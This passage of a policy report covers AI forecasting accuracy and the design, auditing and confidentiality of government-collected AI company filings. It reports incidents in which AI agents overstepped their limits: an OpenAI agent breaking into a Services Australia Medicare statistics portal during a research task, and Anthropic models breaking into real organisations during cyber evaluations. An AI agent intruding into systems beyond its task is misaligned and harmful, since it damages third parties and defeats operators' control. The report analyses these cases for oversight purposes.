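In the survey of April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Panelists had expected progress of that size to take about eight months.

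The experts' forecast for 2026 implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. At that pace, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours in about 17 months, or by September 2027. But the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Some panelists may have expected a slowdown, while others may never have done this calculation, which a forecasting office can do without any new data.

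A different group did better over one year. In a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Some forecasters also gave a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. If they had judged their uncertainty correctly, about 80 percent of these ranges would have contained it.

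| Quantity | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
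| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two tests and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters ignored the existing trend on Cybench, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The revenue forecast was by far the least accurate. If their growth rate was steady, the three companies would have passed $16 billion in revenue in early August, five months before the forecast date.

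### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

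The measured pace of progress, relative to the forecast, depends on how the 15 predictions are averaged. Counting them equally gives a median of 84 percent, but seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, which gives 58 to 66 percent, because they are less uncertain about compute than about the capabilities it will produce. One version of their model put superhuman AI programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 84 percent of that pace they would arrive around July 2027, and at 58 percent around July 2028. That one-year difference would matter to ministers planning a two-year scheme.

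Errors and missing information also affected some of the forecasters' results. Time horizons grew at almost exactly the pace predicted by one version of their model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters estimated that no company had done a training run with much more compute than GPT-4.5's, but said that secrecy made this hard to confirm. They could have graded their prediction about training compute properly if companies had reported the size of their largest runs.

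A scenario is also hard to grade as a forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. The update describes noticeably better evidence and modelling, which made the group more confident but hardly changed the dates.

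### Disagreement about general AI

Forecasters disagree far more about general AI than about test scores. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it happens after 2065. In late July 2026, the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus, which had seen much the same public data as the panel, expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

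Different definitions explain part of the gap. Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, four years before the stronger version. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The panel's organisers first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but they had asked what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030. They corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Another critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) that even the panel's slowest scenario came close to general AI.

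The forecast dates have also moved too much to be reliable. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that Metaculus forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five.

Better data would probably leave much of the disagreement in place. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same figures, often reach very different conclusions. Some disagree about what the figures mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects general AI soon, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who expects it to take decades. They disagree more about how closely test scores track progress towards general AI than about how fast the scores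 will rise, so a filing with perfectly accurate scores would not settle their disagreement.

A panel of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-point scale on which 8 means an impact like electricity's and 9 an impact like agriculture's. AI test results improved greatly between the two surveys, but the experts' average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

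Accuracy on short-term questions does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

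The ministers also need to know what capable AI would do to jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. They disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would progress. Filings on capabilities would help only with the disagreement about speed.

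### When new information helped

A few cases show how much new figures can change a near-term forecast. In December 2024, while people were still answering the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual outcome, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 percent above it.

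OpenAI had measured the 25 percent itself, and the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7 percent. Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, so forecasters who started from OpenAI's number started too high, which may explain part of the overshoot.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an old figure. The organisers gave forecasters a total of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth to the newer figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion instead of $16 billion. That is still too low, but the companies would have reached it about two and a half months early instead of five. The remaining error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many forecasters had expected two- to threefold growth.

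The panel's time-horizon forecast also started from an outdated figure. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, but when the survey opened on 20 April, panelists still saw a best figure of 1.5 hours. If they had started from 3.1 hours and expected the same rate of growth, their median for the end of 2026 would have been about seven hours. Anthropic had the model before METR tested it, so it could have corrected the starting figure before anyone answered by filing promptly.

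New evidence can also show that an estimate was too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario assumed that AI tools were already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025. After its publication, METR released a controlled trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project later said its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because the project did not have that result. Companies could run similar trials on their own staff and file the results.

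### Whether insiders forecast better

The panel's surveys show no pattern of AI company employees giving different dates from everyone else, which one might expect if private information helped much with distant forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. In one survey, 57 of the 277 experts worked in industry, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups, including AI company staff, were small compared with disagreement inside each group.

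Insiders and outsiders gave similar answers in the surveys, but this is weak evidence that inside information doesn't improve forecasts. The surveys mostly asked about 2030 and later, and employees may know a lot about their company's next model but little about the one after it. Many people who work in industry also never see unreleased test results. Few of the questions have come due, so it isn't yet known whether insiders were more accurate.

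The heads of AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejects as too early. Their record so far is poor on the predictions that can be checked. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance at about 6 percent, using a precise definition that Redwood had to write first. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wished the company had also predicted intermediate steps, which would have shown by now whether the forecast was on track.

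### Secret information in government forecasting

Governments have tested the value of secret information in another field, geopolitical forecasting. IARPA's tournament of 2011 to 2015 asked questions such as whether a leader would lose office. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list ways to make such forecasts more accurate: choosing better forecasters, using psychological interventions, combining answers statistically, and letting people express finer differences in probability.

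A 2015 study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is eight months of extra warning, probably more than a government would get from seeing a model's test results before release. But this advantage may not carry over to AI, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the AI outcomes lower probabilities than the experts did.

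In a study by Goldstein and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project, a university team in the IARPA tournament, forecast more accurately than intelligence analysts who could see classified material. The study compared the project's forecasts on 139 questions with prices from the analysts' internal prediction market, where they traded points on what would happen. The project's best method for combining forecasts had an average error score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts. The study is the source of a popular claim that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30 percent, which the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Good Judgment Project* calls a misconception. The method pooled forecasts from thousands of volunteers, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters, as Oliver points out in a forum comment. When the project's volunteers traded in a prediction market of their own, they did about as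 well as the analysts. So access to classified material gave the analysts no visible advantage, and some of their disadvantage came from a thinly traded market.

Written intelligence reports may not have helped much either. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five analysts state their own forecasts, read the reports, and then estimate the probability each report implied. They concluded that the intelligence community's internal prediction market was significantly more accurate than the reports, and that reading the reports did not on average make the analysts more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputes that the market was more accurate. One weakness of the method is that reports use phrases such as "it is likely", so readers have to guess what probability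 the writer had in mind.

AI filings should be more useful to forecasters than most intelligence secrets, because an unreleased model's test score is often what they are trying to predict, while a classified report on a foreign leader may reveal little about a decision the leader hasn't made. The resulting forecasts may still be hard to use. US intelligence agencies sponsored two crowd-forecasting platforms between 2010 and 2020 and struggled to work the results into their analysis (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials neglect forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show them how their own decisions would change the outcome. Forecasts of job losses with and without the retraining scheme would be more useful to the ministers.

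### Which questions filings could sharpen

Filings could improve forecasts most over the next year, mainly by correcting the starting point. If a four-month doubling trend is right and the latest public figure is one doubling behind the best unreleased model, a filing makes the forecast date four months earlier, however far away the capability is. Errors in the growth rate have a larger effect on forecasts of more distant capabilities. If the doubling time could be anywhere between four and seven months, a capability two doublings away will arrive in eight to 14 months, and one six doublings away in 24 to 42. New figures therefore remove much of the uncertainty about the nearer capability but little about the more distant one, for which officials need several years of comparable filings to estimate the growth rate.

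A company's filings are well suited to forecasting its next risk rating. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters estimated whether OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for model autonomy during 2025. The median probabilities were 60, 30 and 65 percent, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time. OpenAI runs the tests behind these ratings before announcing them, so officials who saw the results could have made much better forecasts a few weeks or months ahead.

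For the ministers' three-week software projects, the record suggests that filings could support a useful forecast one to two years ahead, unless progress suddenly accelerates. Beyond that, the arrival date depends increasingly on whether AI takes over AI research and on how well tests represent real work. Forecasters looking at the same figures already disagree about both. Filings would help least in forecasting when general AI will arrive.

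An office could test these expectations on past questions instead of waiting years for new ones to come due. AI systems now forecast well enough to help. Hindustan Times reports that one won the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which hundreds of entrants predict news events, in September 2026, and that a July analysis suggested AI systems had matched superforecasters. Developers can also wipe a system's memory and rerun it on an old question with only the information available at the time, which is impossible with a person. The office could run the same system on each question with and without the filings. It would have to choose a model whose training data ended before the events, or the data might include the outcomes.

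## What reports leave out or distort

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered serious incidents weeks or months after they happened, and OpenAI took about another month to tell the government concerned. Late reports harm victims more than they harm forecasts, but the late discoveries show that a company can report only what it has looked for. Companies also have reasons to distort figures they know well, and some developers file no reports.

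### How late the 2026 reports were

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, gives the dates. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address for public tip-offs. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

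OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The government then took another nine days to tell its own AI experts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

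Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents but reported them much faster once it knew. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Within a day it had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

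In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic also found a set of test runs that the review had missed, including a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs (Anthropic, 2026).

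### What the delays mean for quarterly filings

Quarterly filing would not have revealed the Medicare breach sooner. A report due on 15 July would have left it out, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it, and the next would have been due on 15 October, five weeks after the email. A deadline counted from discovery would have helped only a little. If California's 15-day limit for critical incidents had applied, it would have required a report by 27 August, 14 days before the email but 69 days after the breach.

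The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it. With both dates, officials could tell a company that checks for incidents too rarely from one that delays its reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services could add the discovery date to its form.

Delays in reporting incidents are much weaker evidence about how late companies will report compute, spending and test scores. A company has to discover an incident before it can report it, but it schedules its own training runs and pays for the chips, so it has those figures within days. If it files them late, it has chosen to, and officials can see that a form is missing.

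Incident counts need a different correction, because the count for any quarter will keep rising as companies search old records. The most recent quarter's count will therefore always be too low. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that customers haven't yet claimed for. They compare the number of claims known soon after each past period with the eventual number, and scale up the latest figure to match. If first filings have typically contained 60 percent of a quarter's eventual incidents, a first count of 12 suggests a final count of about 20. To do this, the office would need to keep every version of each quarter's count.

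The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. The week before Kwon appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, using around 7,000 chips. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A company that searches this hard will report more incidents than a careless rival with equally capable agents. Filings should therefore state how many runs the company searched and how.

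### Why companies misreport

A company may understate its progress to avoid regulation, or overstate it to attract investors, customers and staff. These motives can differ from one part of a filing to another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* predicts that companies with strong test results will share them for marketing, while others will leave theirs out or report only some of them. It also suggests that researchers may understate AI's influence on important decisions to protect their own reputations.

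A constant bias would leave the trend intact, but a company's bias can change with its incentives. Suppose the true share of a company's research led by AI is 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent in four successive quarters. The company overstates the share by a fifth in the first two quarters, while it is selling shares. It understates it by a fifth in the next two, because legislators are discussing limits on companies that reach 50 percent. It therefore reports 24, 36, 32 and 40 percent. Officials see a fall in the third quarter, although automation was still rising, and they don't see the company reach 50 percent in the fourth.

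Companies can also change what they measure, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a figure may be near its ceiling, as the share of Anthropic's code written by AI is. But a company could use the same argument to drop a measure that had become embarrassing. A simple rule would require a company that changes a measure to file both the old and new versions for a year, so that the office could join the two series.

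These problems are worst for research automation, because the figures are both politically sensitive and hard to check. Pressure for disclosure is also growing in this area. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework in October that would require companies to reveal how they use AI to develop new models.

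### What outsiders can check

| Filed quantity | Evidence from outside the company | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and buildings | Satellite images, permits, electricity contracts | Who uses the site, and for what |
| Number of chips | Sales and rental records held by suppliers | How busy the chips are |
| Total spending | Audited annual accounts, if the company is listed | The split between training and research agents |
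| Test scores of released models | Independent testers can repeat the tests | Results with internal tools or more computing power |
| Test scores of unreleased models | None without access | Everything |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Little, unless the developer publishes its methods | Most of the recent gain |
| Research speed-up from AI | Indirect signs, such as the pace of releases | Whether AI, staff or compute caused it |
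| Incidents | Victims' records, if the victim notices | Attempts that failed or that nobody noticed |

Physical evidence helps officials detect exaggeration better than understatement. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each able to perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, can perform at most 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If a company claimed a 90-day run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on that cluster, officials would know the claim was false. If it reported 10<sup>26</sup> when the real figure was 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, they couldn't tell from the chips, because the cluster could have performed either run.

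Officials could make it harder for developers to understate their training compute by requiring them to account for all the capacity they receive. A cloud provider or chip seller could report how much it supplied, and the developer would have to divide that total among training, experiments, internal agents and customers. A developer that understated its training compute would then have to overstate another use, and its sales records would limit how much it could attribute to customers.

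Algorithmic efficiency figures and test results for unreleased models would narrow a forecast most, but they come near the bottom of the table. For those, someone independent has to have access inside the company.

### Audits, evaluators, penalties and whistleblowers

An auditor can check that a company applied the same definition each quarter and that the figure it filed matches its records. Auditors don't need to check every figure. Suppose a company files 20 figures a quarter, three of them false, and an auditor rechecks four chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false figure is 51 percent in one quarter and 94 percent over four such quarters. Auditing works for compute and spending, which have records to check against, but much less well for a judgment such as whether Claude "led" a piece of research.

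The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord may not check whether reported figures are consistent. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an article from a Czech news site, reports that an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether companies are keeping to the agreement. The agreement covers internal controls, so a company could pass with badly inconsistent figures. Independence is also difficult because few people have the necessary expertise. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the state office that receives the filings.

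Evaluators working inside a company can examine evidence that its filings omit. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the 2026 break-ins gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The prospect of outside review had already helped, since Anthropic found the January incident while assembling material for METR. But the agreement runs for eight weeks and continues only if both sides agree. To build a time series, evaluators would have to return every quarter with the same questions, even if the company disliked their previous findings.

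The less likely officials are to detect a violation, the larger the fine needed to deter it. If understating a figure saves a company $10 million in safeguards and officials have a one-in-five chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed $50 million. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation. Heavy fines for late incident reports could also backfire when the deadline runs from discovery, because a company can avoid triggering the deadline by not searching its records. Both OpenAI and Anthropic found their incidents through voluntary searches. A better law would require regular searches, punish companies that skip them or conceal what they find, and be lenient with those that find an old incident and report it promptly.

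Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate falsification, because several employees will usually know the true figure. They cost the government almost nothing, and the chance that someone will come forward makes a false filing riskier. But they can't supply figures at regular intervals, and staff who hold shares may lose money by speaking up. They are also unlikely to notice a misleading definition that everyone in the company uses in good faith.

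A forecasting office would probably get the most from combining random audits of the countable figures with regular visits by evaluators to rerun a few unpublished tests. Penalties and whistleblower protection don't produce data themselves, but they would support both the audits and the visits.

### When a total reveals one company's figure

Governments often promise to publish only industry totals, but with four or five companies, one company can use the total to estimate a rival's figure. Suppose developers A, B, C and D spend $6 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion on research compute in a quarter, and the government publishes the total of $16 billion. B subtracts its own $5 billion and learns that the other three spent $11 billion. If B can already estimate C's and D's spending to within 20 percent, it knows that they spent between $4 billion and $6 billion together. A, its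 main rival, must then have spent between $5 billion and $7 billion, so B knows A's spending to within 17 percent.

Estimating A's spending gets easier if one of the other companies is publicly listed. If C's accounts give its spending, B has to guess only D's. With the same 20 percent accuracy, B can then place A's spending between $5.6 billion and $6.4 billion. A company that joins or leaves also reveals roughly what it spends, because the total changes by about that amount.

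Statistical agencies have standard rules for deciding when a total is safe to publish. The simplest requires a minimum number of contributors, often three. A *dominance rule* withholds the total if the largest few contributors account for too much of it, for example if the top two exceed 85 percent. Here they account for 69 percent, so the total passes. The *p-percent rule* asks how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest. It withholds the total if

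T − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> < (p/100) x<sub>1</sub>

where T is the total and x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the two largest contributions. With p at 20, the left side is $5 billion and the right side is $1.2 billion, so the total passes again.

But the p-percent rule assumes that B knows nothing about C and D. A stricter version, the *pq rule*, assumes that rivals can already estimate each other's figures to within q percent, and multiplies the left side by q/100. If q is 40, the left side becomes $2 billion and the government can publish the total. If q is 20, it becomes $1 billion and the government has to withhold it. As outside estimates from groups such as Epoch AI improve, governments will be able to publish less.

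These rules also withhold data when forecasters need it most. If A's spending rose from $6 billion to $26 billion while the others' spending stayed the same, both the dominance rule and the p-percent rule would block publication. The series would have a gap just when one company pulled far ahead, and its rivals could guess why.

Agencies can also blur the figures. The table shows the cost when the true total grows fivefold a year, or about 1.5-fold a quarter.

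| Safeguard | What the agency does | Cost to a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding | Publishes to the nearest $5 billion | $16 billion and then $23.9 billion become $15 billion and $25 billion, which implies 7.7-fold growth a year |
| Random error | Changes each total by up to 10 percent | One quarter's growth could imply anything from 2.2-fold to 11-fold a year; a full year's comparison gives 4.1-fold to 6.1-fold |
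| Delay | Publishes a year late | The figure is a fifth of the current level |

Random error does little harm to a yearly trend but hides a sudden acceleration, which the ministers most need to see. *Differential privacy*, a formal version of the same idea, adds enough error to hide the largest contribution an agency allows, so nobody can tell much about any one contributor. With a cap of $10 billion and a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the typical error is √2 × $10 billion, or about $14 billion, on a total of $16 billion. The method works well for a census of millions of people, but with only four companies the error makes the total useless.

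Publishing the median growth rate instead of a total can still reveal one company's figure to another. If the four companies' efficiency gains are 2, 3, 4 and 6, the median is 3.5. If the company with a gain of 3 knows it is one of the middle two, it can work out that the next company up has a gain of 4.

Companies could also compute a total without anyone seeing the individual figures. Company A splits its 6 into random pieces, such as 11, −8 and 3, and sends one to each of three separate servers. The other companies do the same. Each server adds up the pieces it holds, and the three sums add up to the total, 16. This protects the figures while they are in government hands, but the published total reveals as much about each company as before. Officials also couldn't identify the fastest company or question a suspicious number.

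Publishing only the forecast, rounded to the nearest five or ten percentage points, avoids most of these problems. A forecast combines many inputs, so a rival can't subtract its own figure from it. A sudden rise would still suggest that some company had made a breakthrough.

### Who doesn't file

A domestic series covers only developers subject to that country's law. EU rules apply to foreign companies that sell their models there, but a country with neither such a rule nor its own frontier developer would have no reports to pool. Australia learned about the Medicare breach from an American company, though no Australian law specifically required the company to report AI incidents. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

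Several published estimates suggest how far behind the missing developers are. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. AISI's trends report of December 2025 put the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at four to eight months. All three compare released models and predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gaps may have changed.

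If these estimates are roughly right, an American series would probably record when a capability first arrives, which is what the ministers want to forecast, but would miss its spread to other developers some months later. A security agency worried about hostile states would need to add those months itself. The average gap could also close quickly. A Chinese developer that trailed by seven months but progressed 1.5 times as fast as the leaders would catch up in 14 months, well within the two years the retraining scheme needs. An office should therefore track public test results for foreign and open-weight models alongside its filings.

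Developers' figures for customers, revenue or tasks completed would also understate how widely people use AI, because anyone can copy and use a released open-weight model without the developer knowing. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte.

Secret state projects won't file reports. Barnett points to smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and to military data centres that governments may refuse to open to inspectors. Satellites may spot a large site without revealing its purpose. A secret programme would still need skilled staff, and Barnett argues that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if several disappeared from public work. Intelligence agencies are better placed than a reporting office to look for such signs.

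Thresholds leave out some domestic companies too. California asks only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue for summaries of risks from internal use, so a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells nothing would be exempt. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because they could miss key players, and considered training compute perhaps the most attractive basis. Anthropic's framework for a federal law, summarised by Baker Botts, would partly close the gap by also covering developers of very large models who spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

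### The risk of storing everything in one place

A foreign intelligence service that obtained the pooled filings would learn which company is ahead, what it plans to train next, and how much compute its methods save. Even if the filings left out the methods, rivals who saw a reported sixfold efficiency gain would learn that such a gain is possible and whose staff to recruit.

California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports on internal use, but it sets no technical standard. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent broke into a government server that held statistics, using a method that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated". An office that stores AI companies' filings could likewise be a target for the companies' own agents, as well as for spies.

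Sharing the data with more agencies raises the risk of a breach. If each agency that holds a copy has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, one copy has about a 10 percent chance of a breach over five years. With copies at five agencies, the chance of at least one breach is about 40 percent, and it would be higher if some had weak security. If only one office holds the data, the officials planning the retraining scheme can't see it, but they could manage with the forecast and a description of the evidence. The figures could then stay on a system with no internet connection.

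Officials can also reduce the harm from a breach by collecting growth rates instead of technical details, and by deleting supporting documents once auditors have checked a figure.

### Political uses of a forecast

A forecast of when AI will automate office work would affect elections, share prices and the case for regulation, so politicians would have reasons to influence it. The Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing the process by which companies report incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In November, Michael said the force wanted a framework that would give Americans confidence in the companies, and that otherwise 535 legislators might write a law that "could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government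 will detail laws*). Those are legitimate aims, but they give an official a reason to prefer reassuring figures.

A government could also press for an early date if it wanted emergency powers or more money for its own AI projects.

Statistical agencies usually publish on dates fixed in advance, using methods they have already described, which makes it hard to delay or adjust an awkward number unnoticed. A new AI forecasting office could do the same, but these practices don't prevent political attacks. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. A forecasting office would be easier to discredit than a long-established jobs survey because it would be new and its numbers would rest on confidential data and judgment. The office could let outside reviewers with security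 clearance see the data and publish their own estimate if they disagreed.

### Why imperfect filings can still help

Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed. California's law is meant to ease this by making companies disclose evidence and giving public bodies the means to check it. Forecasters can make a similar argument for disclosure, but poor data improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows how poor it is.

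Suppose public data puts the ministers' capability 24 months away, with a typical error of six months, and filings give a separate estimate with a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the best combination gives the filings a fifth of the weight and has a typical error of 5.4 months. The filings therefore improve the forecast slightly, even though their typical error is twice that of the public data.

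Now suppose every company has understated its progress, so that the filings point to 36 months when the true answer is 24. Without the filings, the office would forecast 24 months. If it gives them a fifth of the weight, it will forecast 26.4 months, and the ministers will still start their scheme soon. If it wrongly believes the filings are accurate to within three months, it will give them four-fifths of the weight and forecast 33.6 months. The ministers will then think they can wait nine months, and the scheme will open far too late.

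The office can learn how much weight to give companies' filings only by comparing old filings with what later becomes public, such as the test scores of models since released. That takes several years of filings, so there is a case for collecting them before they are good enough to rely on.
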